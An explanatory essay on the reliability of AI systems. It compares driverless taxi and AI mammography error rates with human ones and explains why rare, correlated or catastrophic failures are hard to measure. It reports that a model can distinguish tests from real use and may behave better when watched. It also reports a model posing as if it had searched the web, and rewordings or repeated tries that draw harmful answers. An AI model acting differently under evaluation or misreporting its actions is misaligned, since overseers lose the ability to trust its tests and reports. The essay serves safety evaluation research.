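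Readers of the essay added that people don't achieve this reliability alone. Engineers have spent a century designing roads and cars that make human mistakes less dangerous, and surgery killed many more patients before surgeons improved their tools and training. One reader suggested that these tasks would not exist, or would be less demanding, if people were not reliable at them. An AI that takes over such a task has to work in a system that people built around their own weaknesses, which may differ from the AI's.

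The essay used these figures to explain why driverless cars were not yet widely used in 2022. Its author expected AI to match human drivers eventually, but thought each extra "nine" of reliability (from 99.9% to 99.99%, say) would take another round of engineering. Driverless taxis have since covered enough miles to be compared directly with human drivers.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

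| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

The last row is based on three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%.

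Waymo's researchers have published studies using this method in a peer-reviewed journal. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo (2025) reported that the cars in that study had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmarks.

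Teoh and colleagues provide an independent check. Their main difficulty was that companies reported a larger share of crashes than people do. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that people report about half of all crashes, whereas until 2025 a driverless car company had to report even a scraped undercarriage. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

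Waymo's measured safety advantage over human drivers depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) put it at 1.27. Waymo's benchmark includes an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be more dangerous. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, while the IIHS figures imply about 76%. For all police-reportable crashes in the city, the IIHS reduction was 35%.

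Empty cars also explain part of the difference in injuries, because a taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared driverless crashes from all companies with police-reported human crashes. Someone was injured in 28% of the comparable driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. The driverless figure was 44% when the car had a passenger, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash caused an injury. But they can't account for most of Waymo's overall advantage, because its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

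Driverless cars also crash in different ways from human drivers. According to Jang, the share of crashes that involve turning across another vehicle's path is less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also make up a much smaller share, as we might expect without drunk or sleepy drivers. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

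The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. There is also no sound comparison with professional drivers. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) reported on a study that found Waymo's rate of serious crashes to be 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers, but the researchers later retracted the analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data. Waymo's figures also leave out motorways and snowy cities, and its cars can request advice from a remote human in confusing situations. Other companies don't have to publish their mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates.

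Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough to compare deaths. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about one fatal crash per 45 million miles. Waymo's cars had none in 50 million miles, but equally dangerous cars would also have had none about a third of the time, so this is weak evidence that Waymo's cars are safer.

At the same rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, but it includes any that police reports confirmed as fatal in its count of three crashes with serious injury or death. If none of the three was fatal, that would be good evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, but if all three were, the difference from six could easily be luck.

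Waymo has also replayed real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but replaying human crashes can't show whether the software would make fatal mistakes that human drivers don't.

### Breast cancer screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or one that used AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest with the AI's help.

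Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers (its sensitivity), compared with 73.8% without AI, a statistically significant difference. In both groups, 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm. AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% reduction that was not statistically significant.

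The two measures can differ because sensitivity also depends on how many cancers screening finds. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the detection rates as 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

$$\text{With AI: } \frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.55} \approx 80.5\% \qquad \text{Without AI: } \frac{5.0}{5.0 + 1.76} \approx 74\%$$

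If just as many women screened with AI had later discovered a cancer that screening had missed, the interval cancer rate would have been 1.76 in both groups. Sensitivity with AI would still have been 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or about 78%. So about two-thirds of the improvement in sensitivity came from finding extra cancers at screening.

Finding those extra cancers may still have helped. Some would probably have grown until the next screening and been harder to treat. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case finding them exposed women to treatment they didn't need. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes.

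Interval cancers are a better guide to serious harm. They tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at screening, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. But they are rare, and the published rates imply about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. The trial did establish that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on this measure, but it would have needed more than a million women to reliably detect a true 12% reduction.

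The trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, so it doesn't show how AI would do alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a more direct comparison, in which researchers ran a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The AI caught 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader caught 43.7%, but the AI raised slightly more false alarms, for 5.7% of women without cancer compared with 4.8%. Both sensitivities are much lower than in Sweden, probably in part because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, which gave more time for missed cancers to be discovered. When the researchers then tried the system on new patients at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the data had changed enough that the AI's alarm threshold needed resetting. An error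 rate measured on old images may therefore not hold for new ones.

A better AI may also improve most on the cancers that radiologists already catch. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial system. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. Some interval cancers are not visible at the time of screening, so no human or AI could find them in the image.

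### Answering correctly every time

Reliability means getting a task right every time, across repeated tries and small changes, not only on average. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests it with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. To pass a family, a model must answer each variant correctly four times out of four, for 16 correct answers in all. Kelly and colleagues estimated each model's chance of passing from six tries at each question.

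| | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |
| People (original questions only) | 90.8% | Not tested |

The five best of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure, because small error rates add up over 16 answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, it would have passed only about 70% of the families. It did better because its errors were concentrated on about 2% of the questions, which it got wrong almost every time. Someone who knew those questions could predict its mistakes, so it is not efficient relative to humans.

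These results don't show that people are more reliable than the models. People got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than the best models did on a single try, even though the choice of questions favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong and at least three out of four people had got right. They did not ask anyone to answer the same question repeatedly. If people's mistakes were random, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time.

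People and models make different mistakes. Before the researchers removed the questions that people found hard, people scored lowest on mathematics and rule-following, at 76%, and highest on vision, at 84%. The models scored 98% on mathematics and rule-following but 83% on vision. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its score on the stricter measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision.

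The models also shared some mistakes. In one family of questions about space, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, although they rarely failed on the other three. When failures are correlated like this, asking a second model to check the first may not help.

Consistency matters even more for agents, because a long task has many steps. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time, so it has to notice its mistakes and recover from them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in the *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, but still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer work. Agents can now complete much longer tasks, though Mineault and colleagues suspect that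 this weakness remains.

### Guessing

Wrong answers do more damage when they come without warning. In Kelly and colleagues' test, the models asserted something false in 96% of the responses counted as wrong and declined to give a definite answer in the other 4%. People guess too. Three of the four people who answered a question about an event that never happened named a real treaty.

More accurate models did not always express doubt more often when they were wrong. Three of the four most accurate models were OpenAI's, but OpenAI's models overall expressed doubt or offered alternatives on only 7% of the questions they failed. The figure was 14% for Google's models and 39% for Anthropic's, which were less accurate. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so Anthropic's models may hedge more often on all questions, not just those they fail.

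A stronger model can even give more wrong answers than a weaker one. Suppose two models each face 100 questions, and that all their guesses are wrong:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it can answer correctly | 50 | 60 |
| Questions where it guesses | 10 | 30 |
| Questions where it says it doesn't know | 40 | 10 |
| Share of unknown questions where it guesses | 20% | 75% |

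The stronger model gives 10 more right answers but 20 more wrong ones, so it is worse to rely on if a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right answer does good.

Most tests don't discourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model can only gain by guessing. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With a nine-point penalty, that threshold rises to 90%. Developers who train or choose models using tests without such a penalty may therefore get models that know more and also guess more.

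A commenter on alyssavance's essay suggested that a digit-reading program could make almost no errors if it declined to answer the most confusing 0.2% of cases. Another commenter doubted that this would work as well for complicated tasks. Declining also helps only when someone else can take the case, as when a radiologist asks a colleague to look at a puzzling mammogram. It doesn't help a car in moving traffic, which has to act immediately.

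### Common errors and rare ones

Waymo's record is the best evidence here that a machine can make fewer harmful errors than people at a real task. The Swedish trial supports a narrower claim, that radiologists with AI find more cancers than radiologists without it. In both cases, the evidence gets thinner as the outcomes get worse:

| | Common outcome | Rarer and more serious outcome | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
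| Waymo compared with human drivers | About 182 injury crashes, where people would have had about 1,023 | 3 crashes with serious injury or death, where people would have had about 58 | No comparison yet |
| Screening with AI compared with screening without it | About 340 cancers found, compared with 264 | About 82 interval cancers, compared with 93 | No comparison |

Waymo's advantage looks larger for serious crashes than for injury crashes in general, so there is no sign that its cars avoid minor crashes at the expense of causing more severe ones. But the comparison is based on three serious crashes, which is too few to rule out a much rarer kind of disaster. *Humanity's First Exam* has thousands of wrong answers to analyse, but none of them hurt anyone. Wu and colleagues' medical benchmark grades errors by potential harm, but it uses written cases and doesn't measure what happened to patients.

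A rate per mile or per patient also works best for independent errors. One person's lapse at the wheel usually causes one crash, so the number of human crashes next year will probably be close to this year's. Waymo's cars run the same software, and a fault that could stop the whole fleet at once might not show up beforehand in 271 million miles of crash data.

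## Why a lower error rate does not limit the worst outcome

Driverless taxis could have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still do more harm, if one rare fault did enough damage. The harm to expect from a set of decisions is a product of three numbers:

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times p \times s$$

The total harm from errors depends on the number of decisions, the error rate and the average severity of an error. Lowering the error rate does not change the average severity. If an AI makes a tenth as many errors as people do, but its errors are on average 20 times as severe, the total harm doubles.

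Suppose people make a million decisions and get 1% of them wrong, and each error causes one unit of harm. An AI making the same decisions gets 0.1% wrong. Most of its errors also cause one unit of harm, but one in a thousand of them causes 50,000.

| | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a million decisions | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors costing 1 unit | 10,000 | 999 |
| Errors costing 50,000 units | 0 | 1 |
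| Average severity | 1 | About 51 |
| Expected harm | 10,000 | 50,999 |

The AI makes a tenth as many errors and does about five times as much harm. It would be safer on average only if the severity of errors rose by a smaller factor than the error rate fell:

$$\frac{s_{\text{AI}}}{s_{\text{human}}} < \frac{p_{\text{human}}}{p_{\text{AI}}}$$

In this example, the left-hand side is 51 and the right-hand side is 10. The AI's expected harm would equal that of people if each of its catastrophic errors did 9,001 units of harm instead of 50,000, or if only about one in 5,600 of its errors were catastrophic.

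Some people would want more than a good average. A hospital might accept thousands of minor errors to avoid one that killed 50 patients, even if an accountant had given both the same cost. A stronger condition would satisfy them too. For every level of harm x, errors at least that bad must be no more common with the AI than with people:

$$p_{\text{AI}} \times P(S_{\text{AI}} \geq x) \;\leq\; p_{\text{human}} \times P(S_{\text{human}} \geq x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

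S is the severity of a single error. The AI in the example passes this test for minor harm but fails it at 50,000 units, because people never make errors that severe and the AI makes one per million decisions. Even the stronger condition compares errors one at a time, so it leaves out the extra harm that errors can do by happening together.

### Failures that happen together

Suppose a city has 10,000 driverless taxis, and each has a 0.1% chance of breaking down on any given day. If the breakdowns are independent, about ten taxis will stop each day, and almost never more than 25. If instead all the taxis share a fault that strikes one day in a thousand, nothing will go wrong for years at a time, and then all 10,000 will stop at once. Both fleets average ten breakdowns a day, and a passenger who always rode in the same taxi could not tell which fleet it belonged to.

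Even a slight tendency to fail together matters in a large fleet. If ρ is the correlation between the breakdowns of any two taxis, the variance of the daily number of breakdowns is

$$n\,p\,(1-p)\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

where n is the number of taxis and p is each taxi's daily chance of breaking down. With no correlation, the standard deviation is about three breakdowns. With perfect correlation, it is 316. A correlation of only 0.01 raises it to 32, ten times what it would be if the taxis were independent.

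If every breakdown did the same harm, the two fleets would do equal harm on average. But a city with 50 tow trucks can clear ten stalled taxis, while 10,000 would block ambulances and fire engines. Correlated failure, in which many systems fail together from one cause, can therefore make each failure more harmful without changing any system's error rate. People sometimes fail together too, as when fog causes a pile-up, but copies of an AI are more prone to this because they share their software.

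Engineers often protect against failure by running several programs and letting them vote, but this protection also depends on the programs failing independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider three separately written programs that each fail on one run in a million. The system fails only if at least two of them fail on the same run. If failures are independent, each of the three pairs will fail together once in a trillion runs, so the system will fail about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, its chance of failing in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

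Programs written by separate teams do not necessarily fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Shared failures can also be very hard to detect. If two programs fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it.

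### When past averages mislead

The AI in the worked example would often look much safer than it is. It makes one catastrophic error per million decisions on average, but there is a 37% chance that any given million decisions will include none. Anyone who judged the AI on such a run would see about 1,000 units of harm and conclude that it was ten times safer than people.

The problem is worse when the distribution of harm has a heavy tail. The tail consists of the rare, most harmful outcomes, and it is heavy if harm grows so fast towards the extreme that these few outcomes make up much of the total. In this example, each kind of error costs 100 times as much as the one above it but is only about ten times rarer:

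| Cost of an error | Share of errors | Contribution to the average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 9% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The true average is about 1,100 units per error, and one error in a thousand accounts for 91% of it. If someone estimates the average from the first 100 errors, more than a third of the time none of those errors will reach 10,000 units. The estimate will then be around 10 units, less than a hundredth of the true average, and nothing in the data will show that it is too low.

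In many tasks, like checking spelling, no single mistake can do much damage, so a system's average record is a good guide to its future performance. The danger is greatest where the AI controls something large, such as a power grid, or where one mistake can set off others.

### Losses with no recovery

Adding up expected harm also assumes that later gains can make up for earlier losses. Ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, breaks that assumption. If many investors each staked everything every year on a separate bet with a 95% chance of a 20% gain and a 5% chance of losing it all, their expected return would be 14% a year. After 50 years, they would have an average of about 700 times their original money, but all of it would belong to about 8% of them, and the other 92% would have nothing.

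Even a much smaller risk adds up. If a system has a 0.1% chance of causing ruin each year, the chance of surviving a century is

$$0.999^{100} \approx 90\%$$

Such a system has a 98% chance of running for 20 years without incident, by which time most people would probably trust it. If ten companies each ran one, and a disaster caused by any of them would ruin everyone, the chance of surviving the century would fall to 37%.

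These figures assume that the risk never falls. If it started at 0.1% a year and halved every decade, the total risk over all future time would be only about 2%. A small risk of ruin is therefore much more tolerable if it lasts for a short period of learning than if it is permanent.

### How much a clean record can prove

If rare errors can cause most of the harm, people need to know how rare they are before relying on an AI. Often the only direct evidence is that none has happened yet.

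Suppose a system has handled n cases without a catastrophe. If its true rate of catastrophes were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three and treat 3/n as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when some were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death could still have a death rate of 1 in 100. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that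 did not appear in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

The AI in the worked example would be safer than people if it made fewer than one catastrophic error in about 5.6 million decisions. Proving this would take about 17 million decisions without a catastrophe. Proving that its overall error rate was lower would take only 10,000 decisions, in which people would make about 100 errors and the AI about ten. Evaluators can therefore easily collect convincing evidence that an AI makes fewer errors long before they know whether it does less harm.

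In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, the cars would need 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles, without a single death. Other questions require much more driving:

| Aim of the test | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving non-stop |
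|---|---|---|
| To show a death rate no higher than people's, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| To measure a death rate like people's to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| To show a death rate 20% below people's | 11 billion | About 500 years |
| To show a death rate 5% below people's | 215 billion | Nearly 10,000 years |

The first test would take only 3.9 million miles for injuries because they are far more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before putting them on sale. Waymo has since driven almost 275 million miles without a human driver, but largely by running a taxi service, so passengers and other road users took the risk while it gathered the evidence.

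*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The error is serious when the cars are much safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's formula implies that 177 million miles would be enough to show an 80% reduction in deaths, which can't be right, because even cars that killed nobody would need 275 million, a figure that doesn't depend on the normal distribution. The formula is more reliable for a 20% reduction, since about 100 people would die during the 11 billion miles it requires.

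Aircraft controls may have to meet a much stricter standard, such as one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would have to run one copy for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to show that a system meets this standard. With 10,000 copies, it would take 34 years. Butler and Finelli also consider a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, testers could expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000.

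Extrapolating from a program's improvement doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli discuss a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its programmers removed one bug and on 0.08% after they removed six. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the stricter target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Testing is much easier when a system acts rarely in use and testers can run it fast. If it makes one decision a day in use and testers can check one every tenth of a second, testing to the stricter target takes only about 16 months. An AI that advises on a few very important decisions also acts rarely, but it may be slow to test because testers have to know whether each answer was right. For example, it may take years to find out whether a company should have agreed to a merger.

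Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) argues more hopefully in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

But people often know more than the number of clean trials. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the record with other knowledge, and warns that a deliberately cautious limit can lead to bad decisions. For example, a doctor might reject a new drug because 3/n is alarmingly high, even though millions of people have safely taken a nearly identical drug. This advice is sound, but it helps least with a new kind of AI, because there is little earlier experience to draw on. Two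 people with different expectations could look at the same clean record and reasonably disagree about whether the AI is safe.

### What the rule of three assumes

The rule of three assumes that the tests resemble real use, that the system does not change, and that failures are independent. All three assumptions can fail for AI.

KataGo's weakness rarely appeared in ordinary games of Go, but opponents who knew about it could exploit it almost at will. A failure rate measured in ordinary use therefore doesn't predict how often a system will fail when someone is trying to make it fail. Even without an opponent, small differences in a request can greatly change the chance of failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often several small language models would give harmful answers when the same request was worded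 differently. The model Phi-4 had about a five in a trillion chance of complying with a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, but about a 1.5 in a thousand chance for the worst of 25 rewordings.

AI models can also tell many tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it may pass every test and still fail in real use.

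Developers also keep changing their systems. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends Kalra and Paddock's reasoning but points out that it assumes neither the car nor its driving conditions change. Strictly, every software update resets the count of clean miles to zero. A company can argue that an update was too small to matter, but that argument relies on engineering judgement rather than on the miles driven.

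The taxis show why independence matters, because a huge fleet can quickly provide evidence about ordinary crashes but very little about faults that would affect every car on the same day. If all 10,000 taxis run for one day without a breakdown, the rule of three seems to put the daily breakdown rate below 0.03%. But if they share a fault that strikes one day in a thousand, the true rate is 0.1%, and there was a 99.9% chance of a day without breakdowns anyway. To show that such a fault is rarer than that, the city would need 3,000 days without one, or more than eight years, however many taxis it had.

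### Finding rare failures sooner

Waiting for rare failures is impractical, so researchers have developed several ways to estimate how often they happen. These estimates are most needed for chatbots that answer enormous numbers of questions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) points out that in a million answers, a model that is 99.9% accurate will fail 1,000 times and one that is 99.999% accurate will fail ten times, though both would get nearly perfect scores on an ordinary test.

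Williams and colleagues simulated real use to forecast a model's behaviour before its release. They took the opening parts of real ChatGPT conversations with one model and had a newer model write the next reply. They tested the method on four releases, three of them in retrospect, and analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total. Their forecasts of how often various kinds of misbehaviour would occur were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as many.

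Most of the largest forecasting errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might remove. But simulation still needs a large sample. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophe occurring once in ten million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a million simulated ones. The chance of seeing at least one would be about 10%.

Researchers can get more from each sample by making failures artificially common and then correcting for it. Angell and colleagues altered models' internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. For each harmful answer, they calculated how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one, and weighted it accordingly:

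$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here k is the number of answers sampled from the altered model, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The original model produces answer x with probability p(x), and the altered model produces it with probability q(x). Suppose 100 of 500 answers are harmful, and each was 2,000 times as likely to come from the altered model as from the original. The estimated rate for the original is then (100 ÷ 500) ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original instead would give only a 5% chance of seeing any harmful answer.

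The method used a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as ordinary sampling and gave similar estimates. Angell and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

Other methods use the same basic idea of spending more effort where failures are likely:

- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained a copy of a model to make a chosen event more common, and estimated rates as low as one in a billion. For the older model GPT-2, 95% of their estimates for the rarest events typically came within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. They tested only models with up to about 2.6 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.
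- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, check answers while the model is still writing them, and generate more continuations of those that seem to be heading for a failure.
- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, approach a severe failure in steps. If one prompt in ten produces a very long answer, one in ten of those produces a longer one, and one in ten of those produces an enormous one, then the chance of an enormous answer is one in 1,000. They applied the method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with artificial prompts, so their figures do not estimate how often people would get such answers in real use.

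All these methods need a description of the failure beforehand, or at least a way to recognise it. They can estimate how often a model will explain how to make a weapon, but not how often it will do something terrible that nobody has imagined. They can also underestimate a known danger if the altered model produces only some of the harmful answers the original could give.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen so far

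Engineers sometimes estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of river records. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues apply similar statistics to AI. They first estimate the chance that each test query will produce a harmful answer, even if it hasn't produced one yet. They then look at how the highest of these chances rises as the number of queries grows.

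Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will shrink by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The most dangerous query in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1 in 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten most dangerous queries in the test.

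When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake. A simpler statistical method produced forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

This is the most promising answer to the rule of three, because it can give warning of a failure before it happens. But it relies on the trend continuing, and Jones and colleagues tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in queries. People send popular models billions of queries a day, so going from 1,000 test queries to a day of real use is at least a millionfold increase. The researchers also assume that real queries resemble the test queries. That assumption would fail if users changed their approach after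 each refusal, or if people put the model to a new use that had its own dangers.

### Proof, and limits on the damage

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody would think to test. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Kästner (2015) discusses programs that have to finish a calculation in time. When the hardware's timing is too unpredictable to guarantee, Kästner argues that engineers should choose more predictable hardware and prove a time limit instead of relying on statistics. Kästner works for AbsInt, which makes tools for this kind of checking.

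But a proof covers only what someone has stated exactly, and nobody knows how to write "gives no harmful medical advice" as a formula. Butler and Finelli add that no experiment could establish whether formal proof is better than other methods at achieving extremely low failure rates. The choice of method therefore has to rest on other kinds of reasoning.

Engineers can prove things about a simple barrier around an AI more easily than about the AI itself. For example, a small program could sit between an AI and a drug pump and block any dose above a fixed limit. Engineers could prove that the program always does this without knowing why the AI asked for a dose. The barrier would make the AI's errors less severe without changing how often they happen. In the worked example, capping the harm from any one error at 5,000 units would reduce the AI's total to 5,999, below the human total of 10,000.

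A dose limit would also block the unusually high doses that some patients need. It would do little about correlated failure, since 10,000 pumps could all give the wrong dose on the same day without any of them exceeding the limit.

### Human errors have a tail too

The worked example unfairly assumes that human errors never cause more than one unit of harm. Pilots sometimes fly full airliners into mountains, and governments start wars by misjudging their enemies. Suppose that one human error in 10,000 also causes 50,000 units of harm. People would then cause 59,999 units of harm per million decisions, compared with the AI's 50,999. The AI would be safer on average and would also pass the stronger test, because it would cause catastrophes as often as people do and make far fewer minor errors. The risk of catastrophe is a reason to prefer people only if that risk is worse with the AI.

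Comparing AIs with people is difficult because people have much longer records at most tasks. Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, so a single year's deaths give a good estimate of the fatality rate for human drivers. But Kalra and Paddock warn that this rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer.

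The human record is also short for the very worst errors. Countries have had nuclear weapons since 1945 and have never fought an all-out nuclear war. If each of those 81 years counts as an independent trial, the rule of three puts the yearly risk below about 3.7%. At 3.7% a year, the chance of getting through another century without such a war would be about 2%. The true risk may be far lower, but the clean record alone can't establish that.

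An AI with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing ruin would greatly reduce the total risk if it replaced a human risk of 1% a year, but would greatly increase it if the human risk were only 0.01%. If people kept their weapons and the power to use them, the AI's risk would instead be added to theirs.

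## How highly capable systems come to fail rarely and severely

Whether an AI's rare disasters would be worse than human ones depends partly on what causes them. A highly capable system can meet conditions it has never seen, or share a flaw with all its copies. People may trust it with bigger decisions as its record improves, and lose the skills they would need to take over from it. One failure can also set off others faster than anyone can react. All of these failures can happen without misalignment. Engineers have remedies for each, but none works every time.

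### Unfamiliar conditions

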